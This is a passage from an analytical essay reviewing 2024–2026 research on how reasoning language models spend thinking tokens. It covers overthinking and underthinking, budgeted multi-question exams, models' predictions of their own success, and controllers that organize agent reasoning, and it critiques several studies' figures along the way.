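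The exact figures are doubtful. Zhou and colleagues describe a test with one answer to each of 60 problems. Accuracy on such a test can change only in steps of 1.7 points, so a fall of 0.9 points is impossible. Their table of flips is supposed to count every flip from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. That count cannot grow as the starting budget rises, but the number of negative flips in the table grows from 31 to 83. The examples show that models do abandon right answers, but the study is weak evidence of how often they do.

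The method also overrides the decision that matters most here, the model's own choice of when to stop. A model that would have stopped at 5,000 tokens but is forced to continue to 16,000 hasn't chosen to overthink, and 5,000 may have been a good place to stop. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 answers in which the R1 model had used more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy fell with length in these too, but most were answers to hard problems, which a model is more likely to get wrong at any length.

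### Measuring the surplus

Guan, Li and colleagues published the largest of the three studies, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, in October 2026. They let each model reason until it stopped on its own, then cut its reasoning off at points about 256 tokens apart. At each point they had the model answer 16 times and recorded how many answers were right. A model that guessed correctly only once would therefore score one in 16, whereas Caldarella and colleagues would have counted the problem as solved.

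They applied this to 16 chains of thought for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The six models were gpt-oss-20b, two versions of Qwen3 and three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. If k* is the earliest cut at which accuracy reaches its highest level, the two measures are

surplus = 1 − (tokens up to k*) / (tokens in the whole chain)

loss = accuracy at k* − accuracy at the end

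Suppose a chain has 10,000 tokens. Accuracy is 40% at 2,000 tokens, reaches a peak of 90% at 4,000, and is 80% at the end. The surplus is 60%, since 6,000 of the tokens come after the peak, and the loss is the ten-point drop from the peak to the end.

The surplus averaged 64.3% and the loss 9.03 points. Average surpluses for individual models ranged from 41% to 74%. The surplus and the loss didn't rise together. A standard set of 500 mathematics problems had the largest surplus (78.8%) and the smallest loss (1.8 points), while GPQA had a surplus of 61.4% and a loss of 17 points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, the ratio of harmful to helpful steps rose as the reasoning went on.

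The loss is probably an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% at every cut, scores based on only 16 answers per cut will still fall well above and below 50% by chance. The best of about 30 cuts, a typical number here, will score around 75%, so the calculation will show a loss of about 25 points even though the reasoning did no harm. This effect is largest for questions on which a model is unsure, which may partly explain the GPQA result. It is small where accuracy is close to 100%, so the large surplus in mathematics is more reliable.

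The count of thinking tokens also leaves out the 16 answers, each of which could run to 4,096 tokens. When Guan and colleagues cut a chain of thought short, the model could do some of the missing reasoning in its answer.

They also calculated how well various ways of stopping could do if someone already knew the measured accuracy at every cut. Full reasoning was 72.3% accurate.

| What the ideal controller chooses | Share of tokens it needs to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy it can reach |
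|---|---|---|
| For each question, no reasoning or full reasoning | 71.4% | about 73% |
| For each question, a limit on tokens | 35.0% | about 76% |
| For each chain of thought, its own stopping point | 14.2% | about 81% |

Chance inflates the last row most, because that row depends on only 16 answers at each point, while the other two combine the results of 16 chains. The ordering is still informative. For the same model and question, the surplus differed from one chain to another by about 20 points on average. To stop at the right time, a model therefore has to consider how its current attempt is going as well as how hard the question is, as it should according to the theory of metareasoning. Guan and colleagues adapted one published stopping method of each type, and all three fell short of the ideal.

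Surplus reasoning in this sense may still have been worth doing. The value of a computation is the benefit an agent can expect before doing it, whereas Guan and colleagues measured what the reasoning actually contributed. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking it would correct half of the errors. The check raises accuracy to 90%, which may well justify a thousand tokens. But in eight cases out of ten, the first answer was already right, so the check will look wasteful. It is fair to call this overthinking only if the model could have told those eight cases from the other two.

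### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

On some tasks, more reasoning makes answers worse on average, so a model would do better to reason less even if tokens were free. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) looked for such tasks among those that people do worse at when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, such as recognizing images or learning to classify things by a pattern that has exceptions. Asking models for a chain of thought lowered their accuracy on tasks of this kind.

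In July 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema, Ethan Perez and colleagues, in a project led from Anthropic, published *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were very simple counting questions with irrelevant details. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, given a probability that the apple is a particular variety, and then asked how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant number in their answer. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring such details, but when a question resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

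Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Models often started, sensibly, by giving the most weight to hours of study, but as they reasoned longer they gave more weight to features that had little to do with grades. Unlike repeated checking of a sum, this extra reasoning introduced new and worse reasons for an answer.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. They do show that long reasoning can make answers worse as well as waste tokens. Unlike an ideal agent, a language model has no guaranteed way of ignoring a bad idea and keeping its original answer, because its next token depends on everything it has written.

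### Stopping too soon

In January 2025, Yue Wang and colleagues named the opposite error "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They found that models like o1 often dropped a promising approach before following it through. Making the models less likely to write words that signal a change of approach improved their accuracy without further training. A long chain of thought can therefore contain too little thinking about the idea that would have worked, even though a measure based only on total length would classify it as overthinking.

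A dispute about underthinking on a larger scale followed in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

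As the puzzles grew, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first used more tokens. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to use fewer, although they were far below their token limits. The Apple researchers took this as a sign of a basic limitation in how models scale their effort.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test was partly at fault. The models had to write out every move, which takes many tokens, and they sometimes wrote that they were leaving out the rest to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well even with 15 disks. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

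Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the tests. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers excluded the unsolvable ones. But they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time, so the length of the output was only part of the explanation.

Neither side's evidence shows that falling effort is irrational in itself. If a puzzle has no solution, or the answer won't fit in the available space, further reasoning has no value and a model should stop early and explain why. But with eight disks, the solution takes 255 moves and follows a simple, well-known procedure, so patient work would have been worthwhile. Apple's token counts alone don't show whether a model gave up sensibly or too soon, nor would a high count show whether the extra reasoning was useful.

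### Is there an internal signal?

A reliable way to check answers can replace a lot of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) shows this for formal proofs, which a program can check. On one set of problems, a model that reasoned at length and answered once solved 34.8%. The same model solved 36.4%, with about a quarter of the tokens, when it skipped the reasoning and made several attempts, and the checker picked out any that succeeded. Most questions have no such checker, so the model has to judge for itself whether its answer is right.

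Several methods look for such signs from outside the model. Zhou and colleagues looked for words of hesitation, drops in the model's confidence and repeated changes of answer, which were the best single warning that the model was about to lose a correct answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Chenxu Yang and colleagues had the model give a trial answer at points where it might change direction, and ended the reasoning if the model gave that answer a high probability. ThinkBrake, which Guan and colleagues included in their comparison, uses next-token probabilities at points where the model could stop.

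Anqi Zhang and colleagues examined the network itself in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). As a model writes each token, its network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it derives the next token. The researchers collected hidden states at the points where a model had reached an intermediate answer, and trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from them whether the answer was right. The probe was accurate, and it could sometimes predict that an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. When the researchers used the probe to decide when the model should stop, the model needed 24% fewer tokens and was just as accurate.

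This result shows that, at least some of the time, the network contained information the model could have used to stop, and the model kept going. Hindsight measures of surplus leave open whether such information was available. The 24% saving is much smaller than the 64% surplus that Guan and colleagues measured. The two figures come from different models and tests, but a gap like this would be expected if much of the surplus consisted of checks that looked worthwhile when the model made them.

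A probe has an advantage over the model because researchers train the probe directly on whether intermediate answers are right, while reasoning models learn only from the final result. The lack of a penalty for using more tokens can explain verbose overthinking, but it can't explain harmful overthinking, because a model that abandons a right answer loses the reward.

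## Can they choose which problems deserve thought?

A model that receives one question at a time never has to choose between questions. When several questions share a thinking budget, the more tokens the model uses on one, the fewer it has for the others. Giving a model such a budget is therefore a way to test the third requirement, choosing what to think about.

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for choosing which problems deserve thought. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on separate questions, and each answer had its own length limit, so using more tokens on one question never left fewer for another.

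### Points per token

Suppose a model has a total of 10,000 tokens to answer three exam questions. For each question, it estimates how many tokens a full attempt would take and how likely that attempt is to succeed.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9,000 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 6 | 3,000 | 90% | 5.4 | 1.80 |
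| C | 8 | 5,000 | 75% | 6.0 | 1.20 |

If the model starts with A, it can't finish anything else, and its expected score is 6 points. If it divides the budget equally, it can finish only B, and its expected score is 5.4. If it starts with the questions that offer the most points per token, it answers B and C using 8,000 tokens, and its expected score is 11.4.

A would be worth attempting if it were the only question. With a shared budget, however, the net value of a computation is what it gains minus what the same tokens could have earned elsewhere. Although A carries the most points, attempting it gains 6 points and gives up 11.4, so its net value is −5.4.

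Choosing by points per token isn't always best. If the exam had only A and B and the budget were 9,000 tokens, the rule would select B and leave too few tokens for A, which would have earned slightly more. Finding the best set of questions is an example of the knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. It is hard to solve exactly, like the newspaper company's delivery-route problem. A model also has to estimate the tokens and chances for itself and revise its estimates as it works.

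### Exams with one budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave reasoning models exams of this kind in August 2026. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions. The prompt contained every question with its point value, a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, and an instruction to maximize the total score. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. It answered after reasoning, in a separate step that did not count towards the budget.

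The researchers tested seven models. Five were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters: two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They divided each chain of thought wherever the model named a question, to measure how many tokens each model used on each question. The table gives average correlations for the seven models. A negative correlation means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises.

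| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models largely worked through the questions in the order they appeared, and later questions received fewer tokens, especially in long exams. Point values, which the researchers assigned at random for this comparison, made little difference. Harder questions received more tokens, but this effect was weaker in longer exams. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept going once they were working on a hard question, rather than deciding in advance to give it more effort. They had enough tokens to do this only in short exams.

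The open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. Skipping questions makes sense when the budget is too small for all of them, so the researchers also checked whether the models had picked the right ones. They had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then calculated the points per token it could have earned for each question, counting wrong answers as zero.

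The comparison used ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first. The questions a model worked on matched the best choices 59% of the time, the same as random picks would. They matched the earliest questions 76% of the time. Models used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed in the separate attempt. This share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model.

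These figures may exaggerate the models' mistakes. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, and a model may need to work on a question for a while before it can tell that the question is too hard. A question also counted as worked on only if the model wrote at least 200 tokens about it or came back to it. An easy question solved in a few lines would therefore count as left out, even though the model chose well.

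Advice to plan had a limited effect. When the prompt told models that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use, the open-weight models did substantial work on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. But they still tended to work through the questions as printed, and the correlation between their order and the printed one fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. They also didn't direct more of their effort towards the questions worth most, as the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

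In another version, the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, so a model should have started near the end. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the printed order and scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than when the easiest questions came first.

The Qwen3 models are a partial exception to Fan and colleagues' description of the models as insensitive to value. When the hardest questions were printed first, the correlation between the printed order and the order in which the largest Qwen3 model worked was 0.55 if hard questions carried the most points, 0.26 if all questions carried the same points, and −0.25 if hard questions carried the fewest. The model therefore did respond to points, at least when the easy questions were worth the most. The two smaller Qwen3 models also followed the printed order least in that case, and none of the three scored much lower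 than when the easiest questions were printed first.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with asking each question separately and giving it an equal share of the budget, which needs no judgement. They used exams in which harder questions carried more points. With five questions, models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With ten they scored 0.4 points lower, and with twenty they scored 5.0 points lower and all seven models did worse. An equal split was the worst plan in the example with A, B and C, so losing to it is a poor result. But a model that sees one question at a time has no other questions to distract it, which may account for part of the difference.

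Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from a smaller set of exams in which models predicted the output of short Python functions. The budget was 3,000 tokens, about three times what a typical question needed, so a model could finish only a few questions. Because the functions were all short, it could have done fairly well by starting with the questions worth the most points. The four models tested instead worked almost exactly in the printed order (a correlation of 0.99), and the points had almost no effect on how they divided their tokens (0.02).

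### Would people do better?

The exam study includes no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its prompt ended by telling models to "Think through each question carefully", which is poor advice for an exam they could not finish. The models saw the budget only at the start, so they had to track how much of it they had used.

The budgets were also artificial, since someone using a model can usually ask questions separately or pay for more tokens. A shared limit is more realistic for an agent in the current commercial sense, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. Such an agent might have to work through a list of bugs with a fixed amount of computation.

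People make similar mistakes, although no human group took these exams. Carnegie Mellon University's *Students spent time poorly during the exam*, a page of advice for teachers, describes students who may spend too long on early questions or questions worth few points. In *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*, pupils chose which word pairs to study, in some trials with only five seconds to do so. In those trials, they chose an easy pair first 92% of the time when the easy pairs were listed first. When the difficult pairs were listed first, they chose a difficult one first 60% of the time, although they had little time to learn it.

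People can nevertheless adjust to how well a task is going. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, asked people to make words from two sets of letters and let them divide their time as they liked. Participants switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words, but telling them how much each set could yield had little effect on when they switched. Other experiments have found that people who repeat a pair of tasks can learn within a few minutes to divide their time almost optimally. The models in the exam study had no comparable practice because they got no feedback on their scores between exams.

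### Making the plan first

A model that chooses questions badly while solving them might still plan well beforehand. In *TRIAGE* (May 2026), Al Nazi and Dipta tested this with 20 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. They ran ten of the 20 both with and without extended reasoning.

Each model first attempted all the questions separately, which covered mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge, and the researchers recorded its results and token counts. They then showed it about 30 questions at a time, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. Before attempting any again, the model had to list the questions it would try, in order, and assign a number of tokens to each. Every question was worth one point, so TRIAGE doesn't test whether models adjust when some questions are worth more than others.

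The researchers scored a plan by applying it to the recorded attempts:

efficiency = (plan's score − average score of a random order) / (best possible score − average score of a random order)

Suppose a random order would solve 8 questions and the best possible plan would solve 14. A plan that solves 9 has an efficiency of 1/6, or about 0.17, and one that solves 4 has an efficiency of −0.67.

When the researchers ignored the planned token amounts and used only the choice and order of questions, the average efficiency was 0.10. With extended reasoning, GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 0.93 on programming problems but only 0.32 on expert knowledge. Extended reasoning usually made models better at solving questions but not consistently better at choosing them. It did help them recognize questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. On average, models left 47% of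 these out of their plans with extended reasoning and 26% without it.

Average efficiency fell to −0.60 when an attempt counted only if the plan gave it at least as many tokens as the model had originally used. Analyzing one set of plans, Al Nazi and Dipta found that models had assigned too few tokens to 80% of the questions they selected, typically by a factor of four. Dividing the budget equally among the selected questions would have closed more than half of the gap between the two scores.

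The negative binding score mostly measures how badly models predict the length of their own reasoning, and does not show that they choose questions worse than chance. The random order used for comparison had no binding amounts, which put the binding plans at a disadvantage. A model might also write less if it knew its limit. When the researchers told three models their own planned amounts and had them solve the questions again, all three became more accurate, but they stayed within the amounts on only 6% to 37% of the questions. The score of 0.10 is better evidence of how well models choose questions, and it is only slightly better than chance.

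### Frontier models with scarce resources

Later tests have included stronger models from American companies. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave agents a budget for gathering information, with cheap sources and an expensive research tool. On 115 questions that needed the expensive tool, GPT-5.4 never used it with the smallest budget and used it only three times even with the largest, twice what that route cost. Gemini made the opposite mistake, increasing its use of the expensive tool from 1.4% to 19.4% of tasks for which cheap evidence was enough as its budget grew.

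*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini on deciding which kinds of problem deserve a lasting investment. In one version, a model saw 60 coloured balls one at a time and could keep up to three of the eight colours. Keeping a colour earned a point for the current ball and for every later ball of that colour. Three colours made up about 85% of the balls, so it was better to wait until a colour had appeared more than once. The models mostly waited, and only 4% to 28% of their choices were colours they were seeing for the first time.

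The other version replaced the colours with types of mathematics problem, and the model could write up to three scripts, each able to solve later problems of the same type. The types appeared in the same sequence as the colours, but 88% to 100% of the models' choices were types they were seeing for the first time. They soon used up their scripts, often on rare problems.

Choosing at first sight was less of a mistake than it looks, because the models did not know that a few types were much more common than the rest. Wang and Xu calculate that an agent without this knowledge would expect 37.0 points by waiting for a type to appear twice and 36.7 by choosing at first sight. The stronger evidence is that the same models were more patient with balls than with scripts. They could ration a resource, but they did not do so while solving the problems. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off,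 so the test doesn't show whether reasoning first would have helped.

### Do models know what they can solve?

To choose problems by points per token, a model needs to predict its own chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict this chance for each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

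Overconfidence matters much less when a model is choosing among questions than when it can decline to try at all. If the chances of success for A, B and C were all half what the model believed, B and C would still be the best choice, though for 5.7 points instead of 11.4. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let models accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They selected tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

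The models already did part of what Russell and Wefald proposed, since their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they had estimated. But those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to decline more often, and their profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

The researchers switched reasoning off in these two experiments because a reasoning model could have solved the task before making its prediction. In a third, they gave models longer software tasks and asked for a new prediction each time the models used a tool. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models with reasoning on predicted no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, but they cite an earlier study, based on trivia questions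 and drawings, in which models typically predicted their own accuracy at least as well as people predicted theirs.

Stronger models seem to be less overconfident, although the evidence is mixed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on tasks such as configuring systems and repairing software. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two models with about 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

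In the test closest to what Russell wanted, the model had to find its own problems within a field that people had chosen. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them.

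The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were already settled or badly posed. For the other 87, the model's average forecast of success was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts were still useful for deciding where to start. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. If it had attempted only those 17, it would have found nearly half of its solutions with about a fifth of the attempts. This advantage is based on only nine successes, three of which were linked conjectures settled by a single method.

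## Can they combine different kinds of thinking?

AlphaGo repeated one operation millions of times, while Lee Sedol thought in many different ways and used the results of one kind of thinking in another. A reasoning model also repeats one basic operation, computing the next token, so any variety in its thinking must come from how it uses those tokens.

### Several operations in one chain of thought

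A reasoning model can use a few sentences to split a problem into parts, propose an answer, test it on a small case or rule out a class of possibilities. Nobody has to program these operations separately or list them in advance, and each can build on the results of earlier ones.

In August 2026 a team of agents running a Claude model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces some of their reasoning. One agent was trying to show that the number of symmetries in a certain group divides another number. After one idea gave no information, it found that it could count the points on a circle where a related function equals zero, because the symmetries sort these points into sets of equal size. It checked that the argument still worked if some zeros were repeated. But the count relied on a result that the project hadn't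 yet proved, so the agent rejected this route as "too heavy" and returned to its original plan.

This one passage contains a guess, a change of method, a check and a decision about whether a good idea was worth the work. It illustrates what is possible but is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them.

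Tools can perform operations that a model does badly by writing alone. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the output is added to the text. A short program can check a million cases without error, and a proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid when the model's own assessment could be wrong.

A model can also give part of the work to helper agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and chains of thought. Helpers can work at the same time and aren't distracted by the text of earlier failed attempts. But a helper has only the information it is given, so someone or something has to decide what each helper does and which results it gets. This is the same problem of organizing different kinds of computation, but with whole chains of thought instead of single steps.

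### From testing pairs to ruling out many at once

A model may have several methods and still choose badly among them. Puzzles created by Hu and colleagues can test this choice. In each puzzle, the solver must find the two variables that determine the results of a series of trials. The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles, five for each combination of ten logical rules, ten numbers of variables and six numbers of trials. They gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and to the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-Next-80B.

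Models solve these puzzles either by testing one pair of variables at a time, which requires little memory, or by crossing out the pairs that each trial contradicts, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs.

Suppose there are 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and the rule is AND, so a trial succeeds only if both of the right variables are on. If a trial succeeds with eight variables on, the right pair must be among those eight. Only 28 pairs remain, and the solver can ignore the other eight variables. Lee Sedol did something similar when he dismissed every move that failed to address a serious threat.

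Hu and colleagues had another model, Kimi-K2, read each answer and label its method as pair-testing, elimination or invalid. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 86 of 100 answers. By these labels, all four models moved from pair-testing towards elimination as the number of variables grew.

The exceptions were XOR, where a trial succeeds if exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite, XNOR. The DeepSeek models shifted less towards elimination for these rules, and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all. Hu and colleagues explain that a single trial rules out less under XOR, so elimination isn't worth the effort.

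Counting the pairs complicates this explanation. With eight of 16 variables on, an XOR trial leaves 64 pairs if it succeeds and 56 if it fails. An AND trial leaves 28 if it succeeds and 92 if it fails. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, the XOR trial rules out about 60 pairs on average and the AND trial about 43. But the pairs left after an XOR trial still involve all 16 variables, so there is no short list to remember. The models' reluctance may still have been sensible because XOR makes the record-keeping harder.

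Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that models switch from trying possibilities one by one to eliminating them when there are many. The two models without reasoning training switched too, so reasoning training can't have produced the change. All four models had learned from text in which people presumably make the same switch, and they could be imitating it without any sensitivity to effort.

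The pattern was also loose. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the method from the number of possible pairs, the number of trials and the interaction between them. Its pseudo R², a measure that is 0 when the predictors don't help and 1 when they predict perfectly, was 0.16. This measure tends to be lower than an ordinary R², and Kimi-K2's labelling errors would lower it further, so 0.16 is modest rather than negligible. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. For a puzzle of average size, each additional trial lowered the odds of elimination by about 14%. They interpret this as a trade-off in which extra trials make pair-testing safe enough.

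The larger gap is that Hu and colleagues did not calculate an optimal policy. Testing for resource rationality requires estimating how many tokens each method takes and where the solver should switch. In the worst case, the work for both methods grows in proportion to the number of trials times the square of the number of variables. The models may have switched at the right point, too late, or for no benefit. The researchers also say that longer reasoning may reflect a limit on how well the network keeps track of intermediate results, rather than a deliberate use of effort.

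The study also gave each answer only one label, so it doesn't show how well models combine methods within an answer. It does show that models have more than one method and that the puzzle influences which one they use.

### A separate step for deciding what to do next

On long tasks, an agent must repeatedly choose between different kinds of work. Suppose it has a proof that looks right except for one unverified lemma (an intermediate result). It could try to prove the lemma, have a helper check the rest of the argument, or abandon the approach. Most agents make such choices while doing the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gave the choice to a separate controller.

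The researchers, who work at Meta, used the same language model as the controller and as the workers that carry out the task. The controller works in a cycle of four stages:

1. It judges the workers' latest results and updates a short written account of progress.
2. It lists things the workers could do next. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't leave out promising but expensive options.
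3. It chooses an option, taking the remaining budget into account.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results that each will see, or it stops and submits a stored answer.

The third stage serves the same purpose as Russell and Wefald's value of computation, though the controller reaches its judgement in words instead of calculating a value. Workers have no fixed roles and, depending on their instructions, might start afresh, repair a flawed proof or merge two partial ones. A designer therefore no longer has to list the available computations in advance, which was one of the obstacles in 2019.

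For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a simpler agent with the same workers and the same ways of passing on results. It chose each action in a single step after reading the full history of the run. Both agents could make up to 100 model calls for each reasoning problem and 1,200 for each programming task, including calls by the controller. The table gives the simpler agent's score, then the score with the controller, in per cent.

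| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced: 30 olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2: 120 puzzles with coloured grids | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini: 507 problems with many dependent steps | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench: 200 programs to rebuild from their behaviour | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

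The controller improved scores in all 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. Several of the gains are too small to mean much alone, such as GPT-5.5's improvement of about three marks out of 210 on the proofs. The consistency is more persuasive, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share problems and models. On ProgramBench, the controller also scored higher than commercial coding agents that used the same models, with 71.5% against 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex and 67.2% against 65.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

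Part of the advantage came from working longer. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, and its score stayed near 64% however large the budget. Agents with a controller used roughly 89% to 101% of theirs (work already under way could exceed the limit). The designers encouraged some of this persistence, at least on the reasoning benchmarks, where they instructed the controller to continue by default and warned it against stopping too soon. But extra work alone didn't help much. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent gained only 2.6 points as its budget grew and its calls rose from 376 to 768.

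The agents' use of earlier results bears more directly on Russell's requirement. On the olympiad proofs with Gemini, the controller's workers produced about twice as many results as the simpler agent's, and the number of times one result was used to produce another was about ten times as high. The simpler agent could have passed on results in the same way but mostly made independent attempts. Gemini's controller also judged the proofs better than the workers that wrote them. Given one correct and one incorrect proof, its verdicts ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence, which was little better than chance.

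The controller uses calls that could have gone to the task, a trade-off Horvitz and Breese analysed in 1990. On ProgramBench, with a budget of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. The controller also did worse than the simpler agent on LongCoT-mini's chess problems. Dahal and colleagues read a sample of these runs and suspect that extra checking unsettled correct answers, which would be harmful overthinking by a whole team of workers.

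The experiment's budgets count model calls, which vary greatly in length, so the results don't show that the controller uses tokens or time more efficiently. The two agents also differed in several ways, and Dahal and colleagues did not test the parts separately. In the longest runs, the simpler agent had to read a history of more than a million characters, while the controller's account of progress ran from thousands to tens of thousands. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from tidier notes rather than better decisions.

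### A fixed menu of thoughts

*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, March 2026), which cites Russell and Wefald, describes a controller that directs a model's reasoning within a single question. The system treats reasoning as a search through a tree of partial chains of thought. The model writes each new step under a label such as "Direct", "Decompose" or "Verify", and a separate prompt then has it check the reasoning so far for consistency. The system combines this assessment with its confidence in the answer to decide whether to extend, repair or prune a branch, stop with an answer, or decline to answer.

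When several branches remain, it extends the one with the highest score:

score = v + β × √(log(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here v is the branch's estimated quality, n is how many times the system has chosen it, N is the total number of choices so far, and β sets how strongly the system favours branches it has rarely chosen. Like AlphaGo's rule, this rule has no term for the time or computation another step takes.

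With Claude 4.5 and at most 16 model calls per question, the system averaged 79.3% on 15 benchmarks. A single chain of thought averaged 67.4%, and the best rival method, another tree search, averaged 76.3%. Choosing what to drop mattered as much as adding new thoughts. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the full system scored 92.8% with 5,280 tokens per question. Without pruning, it scored 88.2% with 9,850 tokens. When it repaired every faulty branch instead of only the most promising ones, it scored 88.5% with 8,920 tokens.

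The exact figures may be unreliable. Ma and colleagues report 92.8% on MATH with a budget of 16 calls but only 85.3% with 64, and these scores are hard to reconcile.

The two controllers differ most in how much their designers decided. Ma and colleagues supplied the kinds of thought, the list of actions and the formula for choosing a branch, while Dahal and colleagues supplied the four stages but let the model generate proposals for what to work on. Both systems combine different kinds of thinking, but neither learned how to organize them, because neither team trained its controller.

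### Who organized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a human effort to formalize a proof of the theorem when Anthropic's agents finished one first. He confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents' proof was complete and that it followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument, rather than the more modern proof he was formalizing.

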